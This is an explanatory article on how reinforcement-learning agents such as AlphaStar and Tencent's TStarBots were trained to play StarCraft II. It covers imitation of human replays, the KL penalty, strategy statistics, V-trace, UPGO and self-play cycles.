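# Reinforcement-learning agents in StarCraft II: how AlphaStar and DI-star were trained, what they cost, and why the method is hard to reuse

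## What makes StarCraft II hard for a learning program?

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy video game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. Players build an economy and an army on a shared map and try to destroy one another. Since 2017 researchers have used the game to test reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to them. The best-known program is AlphaStar, from the London company DeepMind. It beat two professional players in December 2018 and reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players, in 2019. Its successors include the open-source DI-star and two agents from the Chinese company Tencent, TStarBot-X and ROA-Star. Each of these programs learned from recorded human games and then from a very large number of games against other programs. They needed both largely because of the game's rules.

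### How a match works

In the usual competitive format, two players compete, and each chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which differ in their units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather minerals and vespene gas. The player uses these resources to produce more workers and soldiers, construct production buildings and carry out research. A player who loses every building loses the game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues), the main paper on AlphaStar, gives the length of a match as about ten minutes of real time, though some last an hour.

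Buildings unlock units in a fixed order. To produce a Roach, a Zerg ground unit, the player must turn a worker into a building called a Roach Warren, then turn a larva into the Roach for 75 minerals and 25 gas. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) counts thousands of such dependencies. A program that starts from nothing has to find them by trial and error, without the tutorial that a human reads.

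A StarCraft II player must run an economy and control individual units in battle at the same time, tasks that players call "macro" and "micro", with as many as 200 units on the field. Smithsonian Magazine quotes David Churchill, a computer scientist who has managed StarCraft tournaments for programs, as comparing this to "playing chess while playing soccer". Players also see only the area around their own units. A "fog of war" covers the rest of the map, so they must send a scout to find out whether the opponent is massing troops or adding a second base.

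Blizzard ranks players by a match-making rating (MMR), which resembles the Elo rating in chess in that the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Seven leagues, from Bronze to Grandmaster, divide the scale. In the model Blizzard gave DeepMind, a lead of 568 points means about an 84% chance of winning. A rating of 3,500 put a player in the top 22%, and the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch was rated about 6,336. Players' speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) reports that people typically make between 30 and 300 APM and that professionals often spike above 500.

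### Reinforcement learning in StarCraft terms

A reinforcement-learning agent repeats a cycle that starts with an observation, such as its stock of minerals and the positions of the units it can see. A neural network turns that observation into a probability for each available action, perhaps 60% for training another worker and 5% for sending a scout. This mapping is called the policy, written π(a|s) for the probability of action a in situation s. The agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities, and the game advances. Each cycle is called an agent step and may span several of the game's 45-millisecond time-steps.

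Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, set out the standard definitions. A trajectory is the sequence of situations, actions and rewards in one game:

τ = s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …

The return adds up the rewards, with a discount factor γ that can shrink the later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. AlphaStar received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. The return therefore equals the final reward, and the expected return is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

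The agent learns through the update rule. In a common version, the network also produces a value v(s), its prediction of the return G from the present situation. After the game, the rule changes the probability of each action in proportion to G − v(s), raising it if the game ended better than predicted and lowering it if the game ended worse. The final result doesn't show which actions deserved the credit, so if an agent wins after 3,000 actions, the rule can strengthen blunders along with good moves. The blunders average out only over a great many games. An accurate value prediction helps, but the network has to learn to make one from the same games.

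Trajectories can come from human matches or from the agent's own play. StarCraft II saves a file of each finished match, called a replay. A program can extract the human player's trajectory from the replay and train the policy to predict what the human did, which is called supervised learning, or imitation. The agent can also generate trajectories by playing against the game's scripted opponents, or against itself and its earlier versions, which is called self-play.

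### Four sources of difficulty

At each step AlphaStar had approximately 10²⁶ possible actions. Each action combined one of several hundred types (such as move, attack or build), any subset of the agent's units, a target on a grid of 256 by 256 points, and a waiting time before the next observation. Most of these possibilities come from the choice of units. Sixty units form about 10¹⁸ groups, and the choice of a grid point raises the count to nearly 10²³, before counting action types and waiting times. The total depends on the interface. The 2017 paper by Vinyals and colleagues gives about 10⁸ because its agents select units and command them in separate actions, as a human does with a mouse. This makes each choice simpler but requires more of them. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, cites an estimate of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible game situations, compared with 10¹⁶¹ for two-player no-limit poker.

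The reward is a single number that arrives at the end of the game, and a ten-minute game contains more than 13,000 time-steps and thousands of actions. A poor choice of first building may not hurt the player until the armies meet several minutes later. Coarser actions reduce the number of decisions before the reward but do not remove the problem. *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018), a study of the original 1998 game, counts 250 to 400 high-level decisions in a typical 20-minute game and still describes the final result as too rare a signal for an agent that starts from scratch.

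Hidden information makes even the current situation hard to judge. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues trained networks on 800,000 human games to predict the winner from what one player could see. The predictions were no better than chance in the first two minutes and were right 65% of the time at fifteen minutes. The networks had no memory of earlier moments in the game, so a better design would be more accurate, but it still couldn't observe an army that the player hadn't scouted. Hidden information also hampers the method that worked in chess and Go, searching ahead through possible moves, because that search starts from a fully known position.

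Strategies in StarCraft II also beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An early attack with a few cheap units, called a rush, can kill an opponent who has spent everything on workers. Defensive buildings stop the rush, but the player who builds them falls behind one who expanded instead. AlphaStar's training produced almost 900 saved versions of its agents, and Vinyals and colleagues found around 3,000,000 circles among them in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. An agent that trains only against its latest self can go round such a circle indefinitely, learning the counter to its present strategy, then the counter to that. To address this, AlphaStar's designers used league training, which keeps old versions as opponents.

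It is less clear how much the circles matter. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021) write in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, a survey of game-playing programs, that standard self-play fails to reach a strategy no opponent can exploit because of these circles. But they also class Go as circular, and self-play mastered Go without any human games. Something else must separate the two games, and the best candidate is exploration.

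### Why random exploration fails

An agent explores by trying actions whose value it does not yet know. Usually the policy does this at random, by giving some probability to unfamiliar actions, and the update rule keeps whatever works. The AlphaStar paper uses an example about aircraft to explain why this fails in StarCraft II.

Suppose an agent that has learned to win with ground troops happens to order a building that leads to air units. The building uses up resources, so the army is smaller when the enemy arrives. If the agent does get air units, it has no practice with them, and they fly into enemy fire or sit idle. The agent loses more often than usual, and the update rule lowers the probability of the actions that led to those losses, which makes the next attempt less likely than the first. Air units might win more games than ground troops once the agent had mastered them, but to discover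 this by luck it would have to carry out a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

In a reduced experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, with one map, Protoss against Protoss and a limit of ten billion steps, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, on a scale where a bot that never acts has zero. The game's weakest scripted opponent, "Very Easy", scored 418. The full method, which starts from human games and keeps using them during training, scored 1,540. More training might have raised the first agent's rating, but it was probably stuck rather than learning slowly, since it still rated below "Very Easy" after so much play.

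### Agents before AlphaStar

Programs had played the original StarCraft in open competitions for about a decade. Most combined hand-written rules with search and other techniques. DeepMind's first account of its program, *AlphaStar* (2019), notes that most existing bots sustained thousands or even tens of thousands of actions per minute, which no human can do. Yet none had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. Programs that learned had some success against other bots. LastOrder, the program in *Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft*, won 83% of its games against the entrants of a 2017 competition, though it had trained against those same entrants.

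In August 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard released the StarCraft II Learning Environment, which lets a program play the game. Its Python component, PySC2, presents the map as a stack of coarse images, each showing one property such as terrain height or unit type. It accepts about 300 kinds of action that imitate mouse and keyboard input. Researchers still build on it, as in the benchmark *Two-Bridge* (2026). The opponent is the game's own scripted AI, which has ten levels, the top three of which cheat by getting extra resources or seeing hidden areas.

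In the first experiments on the full game, Vinyals and colleagues trained three network designs against the easiest computer opponent, with 100 runs per design and 600 million steps per run. No agent learned to win a single game. When the reward was the game's result, the most successful agent avoided losing by lifting its Terran buildings, which can fly, out of reach until the 30-minute limit produced a draw. The team also tried a more frequent reward, the running score that Blizzard computes from resources, units and buildings. This reward was easier to earn, but it didn't lead agents toward winning. Most of them kept their first workers mining and built nothing.

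The release also included seven mini-games that each isolate one skill, and the agents did better in these. In a fight between Marines and Roaches, the best agent averaged 101 points, against 41 for a novice human and 215 for a Grandmaster. In a task closer to the full game, where the player must gather resources and put up the right buildings before training Marines, the best agent averaged 6 points, while both humans averaged more than 130. By June 2018, a DeepMind agent with a better network had passed the Grandmaster's score in four of the seven mini-games (*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

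Researchers made progress on the full game by simplifying the problem. Pang and colleagues, at Nanjing University, turned common sequences of clicks in expert replays into single "macro-actions". After training on one machine, their agent won over 93% of games against level 7 of the built-in AI, the strongest level that does not cheat. It played on a small map and built only two kinds of military unit. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, Berkeley, 2018) split the game among six modules and trained two of them by self-play. The resulting agent won 87% or 94% of Zerg-against-Zerg games against level 5, depending on whether the fog of war was on.

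Tencent's TStarBots relied most openly on hand-coded knowledge. Sun and colleagues defined 165 macro-actions for Zerg, such as "build a Roach Warren", and wrote scripts that checked the prerequisites and picked the worker and the site. Their learning agent, TStarBot1, chose a macro-action about every two seconds, which cut a game to between 300 and 1,200 decisions. In the reported runs it used only three of the 100 combat actions. It learned from wins and losses alone, with no human games. The choice of opponents probably helped. Random macro-actions scored 13% against level 1 and nothing against level 2, so including level 1 gave the agent some reward from the start.

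TStarBot1 trained for one to two days on one graphics processor (GPU) and 3,840 CPUs. It needed about seven million games to reach a 75% win rate against level 10 of the scripted AI, and it finished at 81%. Win rate against the scripted AI was evidently a poor guide to strength against other opponents. TStarBot2, a companion program that used no learning, scored 90% against the same level, but TStarBot1 always beat it by rushing with Zerglings, cheap early units that TStarBot2's rules couldn't counter.

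TStarBot1 showed the same weakness against human players. In an informal test against players from the Platinum and Diamond leagues, well below Grandmaster, it won two games and lost nine, and it lost consistently once a human had recognized the Zergling rush. Sun and colleagues suggested that the scripted opponents used too few strategies for it to learn variety, and that random exploration seldom reached the advanced units deep in the technology tree.

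## What does AlphaStar take from recorded human games?

AlphaStar first learned to imitate nearly a million human games and kept using them while it practised against other agents. It therefore did not have to discover by chance the advanced units that TStarBot1 had seldom reached. Both phases train the same neural network, so what the agent can learn from a replay depends on how that network handles a single decision.

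### From observation to action

AlphaStar's network receives a list, a map and a set of single numbers, according to the tables that Vinyals and colleagues published. The list holds up to 512 units and buildings, with the type, owner, position, health and current orders of each. The map is a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with several layers that show such things as the height of the ground and where a player can build. The single numbers include the player's resources and the time.

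A transformer, the kind of network that also underlies language models, processes the list. For each unit, it calculates how much every other unit matters and weights their information accordingly. It produces a vector, or row of numbers, for each unit, so the enemy worker's vector can reflect the three Stalkers nearby. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, processes the map by combining each square with its neighbours, and it shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. To give this part of the network the units' positions, AlphaStar compresses each unit's vector to 32 numbers and writes them onto the unit's square of the map, as Yekun (2019) explains in *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II*. Vinyals and colleagues call this a scatter connection.

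The network then combines everything into one vector and passes it to a long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from each step to the next and learns what to keep. If a scout saw enemy aircraft a minute ago and they have since flown out of view, the LSTM can retain that information. The version that beat two professionals in December 2018 already combined a transformer with an LSTM (DeepMind, 2019).

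The network chooses the action one part at a time. In the example it might pick "attack" as the action type, then a delay of eight time-steps (about a third of a second) before it next observes the game, then whether to carry out the order at once or add it to a queue, then the three Stalkers, and finally the worker as the target. After each choice it adds a code for that choice to a running summary, and the next part of the network reads the summary. The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

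π(a|s) = π(type|s) × π(delay|s, type) × π(queue|s, type, delay) × π(units|s, type, delay, queue) × π(target|s, all earlier choices)

AlphaStar chooses the parts of an action one at a time, just as a language model builds a sentence word by word. This turns one choice among 10²⁶ actions into a series of choices, each with at most 65,536 options, the number of points on the target grid.

The number of units changes during the game, so AlphaStar chooses units with a pointer network. The network computes a vector describing the kind of unit to select, compares it with a vector for every unit on the list, and gives the best matches the highest probability. It picks one unit, updates the summary and repeats, up to 64 times.

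Programmers wrote some of AlphaStar's knowledge of the game by hand. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), a critique based on a reimplementation of the program, points out that the code restricts which unit types can perform which actions. The game's interface doesn't supply that information, so a programmer has to enter it.

Vinyals and colleagues chose the components by testing how well each design learned from replays, which is easier to measure than success in self-play. They had agents trained only by imitation play the Elite bot, a strong scripted opponent that comes with the game. The simplest design won 0% of its games. Adding the choice of delay raised this to 7%, the pointer network to 36%, the transformer to 71% and the scatter connections to 87%. Competent imitation evidently depends on the network's design as well as the replays. The finished network has 139 million weights,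 the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 55 million to play. The rest are for the value predictions that guide training.

### Learning to predict what humans did

The training set was 971,000 replays from players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. They came from game versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, so the rules and units hardly varied. DeepMind trained a separate policy for each race. At each step of a replay, the network received what the human player could observe and assigned a probability to each possible next action. The training program then adjusted the weights to make the human's choice more likely.

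The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, over the same actions:

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

This error is zero when p and q agree, and grows as q gives less probability to actions that p favours. In a replay, p puts all its probability on the action a that the human took, so the formula reduces to −log q(a). The error is 2.3 if the network gave that action a 10% chance, and 0.7 if it gave it a 50% chance.

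The error for a whole action adds up the errors of its parts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, a scaled-down reimplementation from Nanjing University, write it as

L = L(type) + L(delay) + L(queue) + L(units) + L(target unit) + L(target point)

where the target terms count only if the action has such a target. The network therefore gets partial credit. If it predicts the attack and the Stalkers correctly but expects a different target, only the last part of the error is large.

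This measure doesn't depend on whether the human's action was good, so the network learns the habits of a 3,500-rated player along with those of a professional. To correct for this, Vinyals and colleagues trained the network further on 16,000 replays whose winners were rated above 6,200, close to the level of the professional Dario Wünsch. This fine-tuning raised its win rate against the Elite bot from 87% to 96% in Protoss-against-Protoss games.

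The fine-tuned agents then played 30 games per race against people on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service. Without having learned anything from playing games themselves, they reached ratings of 3,947 for Terran, 3,607 for Protoss and 3,544 for Zerg. The average, 3,699, is higher than the ratings of 84% of human players, and no earlier program described above had come close to it.

Still, 3,699 is only just above the minimum rating for the training set and 2,500 points below the players whose wins DeepMind used for fine-tuning. On Blizzard's scale, an agent that far behind would almost never beat them. Something similar happened in Go. Yin and colleagues report that AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, learned from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an online server, but that its imitation network reached only about amateur 3 dan. One likely reason is that small errors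 accumulate. An imitator that places a building badly or loses a few workers soon reaches situations that strong players rarely get into, so the replays contain few examples of how to recover. Learning to predict an action also doesn't teach the network why the player chose it.

In this phase, Vinyals and colleagues cared more about covering the range of human play than about playing well, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent sometimes does. The imitation agents could build every unit in the game and played differently from one game to the next.

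### The strategy statistic z

A network that only predicts the next action has to average over many kinds of player. After the same opening minute, one human prepares a rush and another expands. To separate such plans, DeepMind extracted from each replay a summary called z, which has two components:

- the build order, meaning the first 20 buildings and units that the player constructed, in sequence;
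- the cumulative statistics, meaning which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game.

If a player later attacked with cloaked aircraft, z would list the early buildings in order and mark the aircraft and the cloaking upgrade as present. It would not specify how to fly the aircraft or when to attack.

During imitation, the network received z as an extra input, so it learned the policy π(a|s, z), the probability of an action a given the situation s and the plan z. In 10% of cases, the designers set z to zero, so the network had to predict the action without a plan. The resulting agent can follow a strategy it is given or choose its own. AlphaStar used z only in training and played its rated games against humans without it.

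DeepMind also trained 17 kinds of test opponent by fixing z to hand-picked strategies, such as early flying units or a "cannon rush", in which the player builds gun towers next to the enemy base.

### How human games guide reinforcement learning

When AlphaStar moves on to playing against other agents, the human data enters in three ways.

The simplest thing AlphaStar takes from human games is its **starting weights**. Every agent begins reinforcement learning with the weights of the imitation network, so it can gather minerals, build an army and attack from the first game. It wins some games and loses others, which lets the update rule compare successful play with unsuccessful play. An agent with random weights would mostly produce failures to compare. But the starting weights don't constrain later training. If ground troops win slightly more often than aircraft in the first million games,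 the update rule can reduce the use of aircraft until the agent no longer builds them.

The **KL penalty** counteracts this drift. Throughout reinforcement learning, the training program compares the agent's current probabilities with those of the original imitation policy and penalizes the difference, using the same KL divergence as before. Suppose the imitation policy gives a 90% probability to a building for ground troops and 10% to one for aircraft. If the current policy has shifted to 99% and 1%, the divergence is 0.14. If aircraft fall to 0.1%, it rises to 0.37, and it grows without limit as their probability approaches zero. The penalty therefore lets the agent use a human strategy rarely but strongly discourages it from dropping the strategy altogether.

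The penalty is one term in a weighted sum that also includes game results, so a large enough advantage in winning can outweigh it. The penalty also affects the agent's style. AlphaStar's interface lets it select any set of its units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than a human can. Vinyals and colleagues observe that the agent hardly seems to exploit this, and they attribute this to its having started from human play.

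The **z rewards** push the agent toward complete strategies. Before a game, the training program draws a z at random from the human replays and gives it to the main agent, which will eventually play against people. Liu adds that the replay must match the game's race and map, and that at each step the program compares the agent's progress with the human's at the same point. The reward falls as the agent strays further from the human's play.

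AlphaStar uses two standard measures of how far the agent has strayed from its z. For the build order, it uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the human built a pylon, a gateway, a second base and a gas extractor, and the agent skipped only the second base, the distance is 1. For the cumulative statistics, it uses Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ. If z includes an aircraft and its cloaking upgrade, and the agent never builds the aircraft or gets the upgrade, those two entries add 2 to the distance.

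Each of these rewards is active with a probability of only 25%, so in many games the agent plays to win with less guidance or none. The network also predicts value separately for each reward, so that following the plan better than expected is not mistaken for doing better than expected at winning.

Some plans, such as using the air units discussed earlier, lose games until an agent has mastered every part of them. David Choi, who helped design AlphaStar at DeepMind, gives the Banshee, a Terran aircraft, as another example in his 2020 master's thesis. It is effective only if the player also scouts the opponent, constructs the right buildings, researches the cloak that makes it invisible and controls it well.

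The z rewards help because the agent receives them for each correct step, even in games it loses. An agent whose z contains Banshees keeps building them and practices flying them, and the reward for winning can then improve how it uses them. The imitation policy also helps, since it already roughly imitates how human players use Banshees.

### What each use of human data adds

Vinyals and colleagues measured these contributions with an ablation, an experiment that trains versions of a system with some components left out. This is the reduced experiment introduced earlier (one map, Protoss against Protoss, ten billion steps). The table adds the versions between the agent without human data and the full method.

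| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation alone, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

The game's scripted Elite bot scores 603 on this scale. An agent trained only to imitate human players scores higher than the bot, and nearly 800 points higher than an agent trained by reinforcement learning without human games.

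More surprisingly, reinforcement learning adds little when the human data supplies only the starting weights. The trained agent gains 84 points over the imitator, which makes it only slightly more likely than not to win a game between them. Adding the KL penalty brings another 380 points, enough to win between seven and eight games in ten against the version without it. In this experiment, the human games helped reinforcement learning more as a continuing constraint than as a head start. A plausible explanation is the drift described above, in which an agent free to move away from human play drops strategies it will need against other opponents. Adding the z component brings a further 140 points, enough to win about six games in ten against the version without it.

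The sizes of these gains depend on the order in which DeepMind added the components. The KL penalty and z both keep human strategies in use, so their effects partly overlap, and the table does not show what z would contribute without the penalty. If DeepMind had added z first, much of the gain now attributed to the penalty might have been attributed to z.

The ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. Each rating is based on 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents, which included the 17 kinds trained with hand-picked values of z and 40 early agents from AlphaStar's full training run. All of these test agents were derived from human play, so the test favours agents that stay close to human strategies over those that developed their own style. This can't explain the score of 149, because that agent also rated below the "Very Easy" bot, which was made without DeepMind's replays.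 It could account for part of the gap between 1,020 and 1,540. The bias was acceptable for DeepMind's purposes, since the finished agent was going to play against humans.

The shortened run is a more serious limit. The ablation's ten billion steps would take a little over two days at the full training's rate of about 50,000 steps per second for each agent, while the full training lasted 44 days. The ablation also left out the exploiters, agents trained to find weaknesses in others, which are another source of unfamiliar strategies. With more time and more varied opponents, an agent might rely less on the KL penalty. Results might also differ for Terran and Zerg, which have different units and openings. And since every version used either the whole replay set or none of it, the experiment doesn't show how many replays the method needs. DI-star and other later agents, trained on different replay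 sets, give some indication.

### Does imitation hold the agent back?

Liu argues that AlphaStar relies too heavily on human data. AlphaGo used human games only to set its starting weights, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and became stronger. AlphaStar uses them in three ways, and Liu argues that two of these, the KL penalty and the z rewards, encourage it to copy people when it should be exploring. Liu thinks one reason to build such an agent is to find strategies that humans have never found.

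Liu's review of 90 games that AlphaStar played online gives the complaint some support. In 93% of its Zerg games, the agent built a second base and then attacked with Ravagers, a long-range ground unit. In most of its Protoss games, it relied on harassment with the same two units. The finished agent had lost most of the variety that the human data preserved during training. But Liu attributes this mainly to the league, which trains each agent toward a single best response to its mixture of opponents, so the human data may not be at fault.

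Each added constraint made the agent stronger in the ablation, which is evidence against a simple form of the objection. The ablation can't show whether an unconstrained agent would eventually overtake the others with a much longer run and opponents that don't play like humans. Other groups have since tested this more directly by training agents without human games.

The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is also less damaging than it looks. Yin and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as searching ahead from each position and training its network to match the moves the search rated highest, so it could produce its own examples of better play. AlphaStar has no search, and human replays were its only source of competent examples at the start.

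Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that imitating human play in this way requires many demonstrations, so it suits only domains that have them. They regard the idea behind z as general, but they built it from openings and unit types because they knew what distinguishes one StarCraft strategy from another. Someone applying the method to a different task would need an equivalent summary of a plan and a way to measure how closely an agent has followed it.

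## How does AlphaStar improve by playing against itself?

Imitation made AlphaStar stronger than 84% of human players. It then reached Grandmaster by playing against other agents for 44 days. Throughout, the training program had to determine how to change the probability of each action the agent had taken and which opponent the agent should face next.

### Predicting who will win

The update rule described earlier depends on the network's prediction of the game's result, written V(s). Like the result, V(s) lies between −1 and +1. Ignoring draws, V(s) = 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning.

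A poor prediction makes the updates noisy. Suppose the opponent is preparing a rush that the agent hasn't scouted. The game looks even to the agent, so V(s) is about 0. When the attack arrives, V(s) drops to −0.8, and the update rule lowers the probability of whatever the agent did just before, which may have been a sensible order for another worker.

To reduce this noise, Vinyals and colleagues give the value network the opponent's observations as well as the agent's. The network can then predict about −0.7 while the opponent is still preparing, and the worker order no longer coincides with a large drop. AlphaStar still can't see through the fog of war, because the policy never receives the opponent's observations and the value network isn't used in real matches. The rule subtracts the same prediction whichever action the agent chooses, so a better prediction reduces the noise in the updates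 without changing their average direction. The method needs access to both sides of the game, which is easy when one program runs both players.

An agent whose value network saw both sides' observations won 82% of its games, compared with 22% for an agent whose value network didn't see the opponent's. The team trained both agents against a fixed group of ten opponents from the early days of the full training run, so that changes in the opponents couldn't affect the comparison. Less detailed information about the opponent may provide much of the same benefit. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a Tencent agent whose value network receives only summary statistics about the opponent, such as unit counts and upgrades. This made the value network about 30 times smaller than AlphaStar's, and the agent still trained well.

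The value network also needs a target to learn from. The obvious one is the final result, but it is noisy, since a strong opening counts as −1 if the agent blunders ten minutes later. Another possible target is the network's own prediction one step later, which is steadier but wrong whenever the network is wrong. AlphaStar uses a standard method called TD(λ), short for temporal-difference learning, which blends the two. Without a discount, the target Gₜ at step t is

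Gₜ = rₜ + (1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁

where rₜ is the reward and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the target is the final result, and with λ = 0 it is the next prediction.

In a simplified game of four actions, the players start level, so V is 0. The agent scouts, and V rises to 0.2. It kills a group of enemy workers, and V rises to 0.5. It then chases the survivors into an ambush, which lowers V to −0.1, and loses the last fight and the game. If λ is 0.8, the target for the starting position is −0.40. This is higher than the final −1 because the blend includes the agent's early lead.

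### Learning from outdated games

In AlphaStar, programs called actors play the games and send the trajectories to a separate program, the learner, which adjusts the network. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) developed this arrangement at DeepMind in *IMPALA* so that the actors and the learner don't have to wait for each other. Their system processed 250,000 frames per second on a simple 3D task, more than 30 times the rate of an earlier method on a single machine.

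The learner has usually changed the policy by the time a trajectory arrives. AlphaStar's actors fetch the latest weights only every ten seconds, and the learner uses each trajectory twice. The learner therefore has to improve the current policy, π, using actions that an older policy, μ, chose. This is called off-policy learning.

Actions that the old policy favoured appear too often in such data. The usual correction multiplies each update by the ratio π(a|s)/μ(a|s). If the old policy gave an attack a 20% chance and the current one gives it 10%, the attack counts half as much. But an action whose probability has risen from 0.1% to 10% would count a hundredfold, and a few such actions could outweigh the rest of the batch.

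V-trace, the correction that Espeholt and colleagues introduced, puts a cap on the ratio. With a cap of 1, the weight is

ρₜ = min(1, π(aₜ|sₜ)/μ(aₜ|sₜ))

and the learner changes the policy's weights in the direction

ρₜ (rₜ + vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ)) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action aₜ more likely. The bracket measures how much better the game went after the action than the network had predicted, and a negative bracket makes the action less likely. The term vₜ₊₁ is an estimate of the return from the next step on. V-trace computes it backwards from the end of the trajectory:

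vₜ = V(sₜ) + ρₜ(rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) + cₜ(vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ₊₁))

This estimate starts from the network's prediction and adds the error in that prediction over one step, then the errors from later steps. The factor cₜ is the same ratio with its own cap. Espeholt and colleagues show that the cap on ρ biases the estimate, because it then describes a policy somewhere between the old one and the new one. The cap on c affects only how quickly the estimate settles.

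Errors from later steps are multiplied by the product of the c factors, which shrinks quickly in StarCraft II. If the ratio is 0.8 at each of 20 steps, the product is about 0.01, so events 20 steps later hardly affect the estimate. Vinyals and colleagues found the problem especially severe with AlphaStar's large set of actions, because many different actions have almost the same effect. For example, attacking with eleven Marines and attacking with twelve are separate actions. The current policy may give a low probability to the exact group that the old policy picked, even though it would often attack with a similar one.

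DeepMind addressed this problem in the policy by treating the action type, the delay and the remaining parts of the action as independent and updating them separately. Suppose the current policy is 0.9 times as likely as the old one to choose to attack, 0.9 times as likely to choose the same delay, and 0.5 times as likely to choose the same units and target. The probability ratio for the whole action is about 0.4, but with separate updates the choice to attack keeps its ratio of 0.9. The parts aren't independent, since a sensible target depends on the type of action, but the assumption lets the learner use more of each trajectory.

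DeepMind trained the value network with TD(λ), without the correction. This biases the network's predictions toward the older policy but makes them fluctuate less.

### Crediting good moves in lost games

A lost game may contain thousands of good decisions. AlphaStar's designers added a second policy update, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), which can reward these decisions even though the agent lost. It replaces the result with an "upgoing return", U:

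- Uₜ = rₜ + Uₜ₊₁ if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁)
- Uₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s. Estimating it for 10²⁶ possible actions would be impractical, so AlphaStar uses the reward plus the prediction for the situation that follows, Q(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁). The condition therefore checks whether the agent's next action left it at least as well off as before. As long as the actions pass this check, the return follows the actual game. At the first action that makes things worse, it stops and uses the prediction from just before that action. The learner then changes the policy in the direction

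ρₜ (Uₜ − V(sₜ)) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

with the same capped ratio ρₜ as before. In the four-action game above, the comparison with a rule that uses only the final result looks like this:

| Action | V before the action | Final result minus V | Upgoing return U | U minus V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Kills workers | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Chases into the ambush | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
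| Loses the last fight | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

A rule based only on the result makes all four actions less likely. It reduces the probability of the raid on the workers more than that of the final fight, because the agent was doing well when it raided, which made the loss a bigger surprise. UPGO makes the scouting and the raid more likely and makes only the two mistakes less likely.

UPGO is optimistic. It credits the agent's action even if V rose because the opponent blundered, and it ignores later trouble that the action may have caused. This is a reason to use UPGO alongside V-trace, as AlphaStar does, rather than as a replacement.

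In the tests against ten fixed opponents, the agent trained with V-trace alone won 49% of games. Switching the value network to TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. The larger gain came from removing a correction that is sound in theory. The old and new policies were presumably similar enough that the resulting bias did less harm than the information lost through the shrinking product. V-trace may matter less for the policy than these figures suggest. Han and colleagues replaced it with PPO, a common method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and saw little difference over five days of training.

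The complete update is a weighted sum of V-trace, UPGO and the value errors, for winning and for following z, plus the KL penalty that keeps the agent near human play. The sum also includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

### Why plain self-play runs in circles

Even a perfect update rule teaches the agent to beat only the opponents it meets. In plain self-play, the opponent is the agent's current version, so the agent can cycle through the same strategies, as described earlier. DeepMind attributes this to forgetting. In rock-paper-scissors, once no opponent plays rock, the agent gets no reward for remembering how to beat it, so it can lose to rock again.

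*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) distinguishes transitive games from cyclic ones. In a transitive game, an agent that improves against one opponent tends to improve against the others, so self-play works. In a game with cycles, an agent may improve against one opponent while getting worse against another. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes the extreme case, a fully cyclic game, where losses to other possible opponents always offset a gain against one.

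In StarCraft II, controlling units more precisely helps against every opponent, but a rush, a defence and an early second base each beat one of the other two and lose to the other. An agent in self-play could therefore get steadily better at control while cycling through the same strategies.

In fictitious self-play, the training program saves old versions of the agent and makes the agent play against all of them equally often. In rock-paper-scissors, if the saved versions are one that plays rock and one that plays paper, the agent's best choice is still paper, which beats rock and draws against paper. Switching to scissors gains nothing, because scissors beats paper but loses to rock. The preferred choice still changes, but less and less often, and the share of each choice among the saved versions approaches one third.

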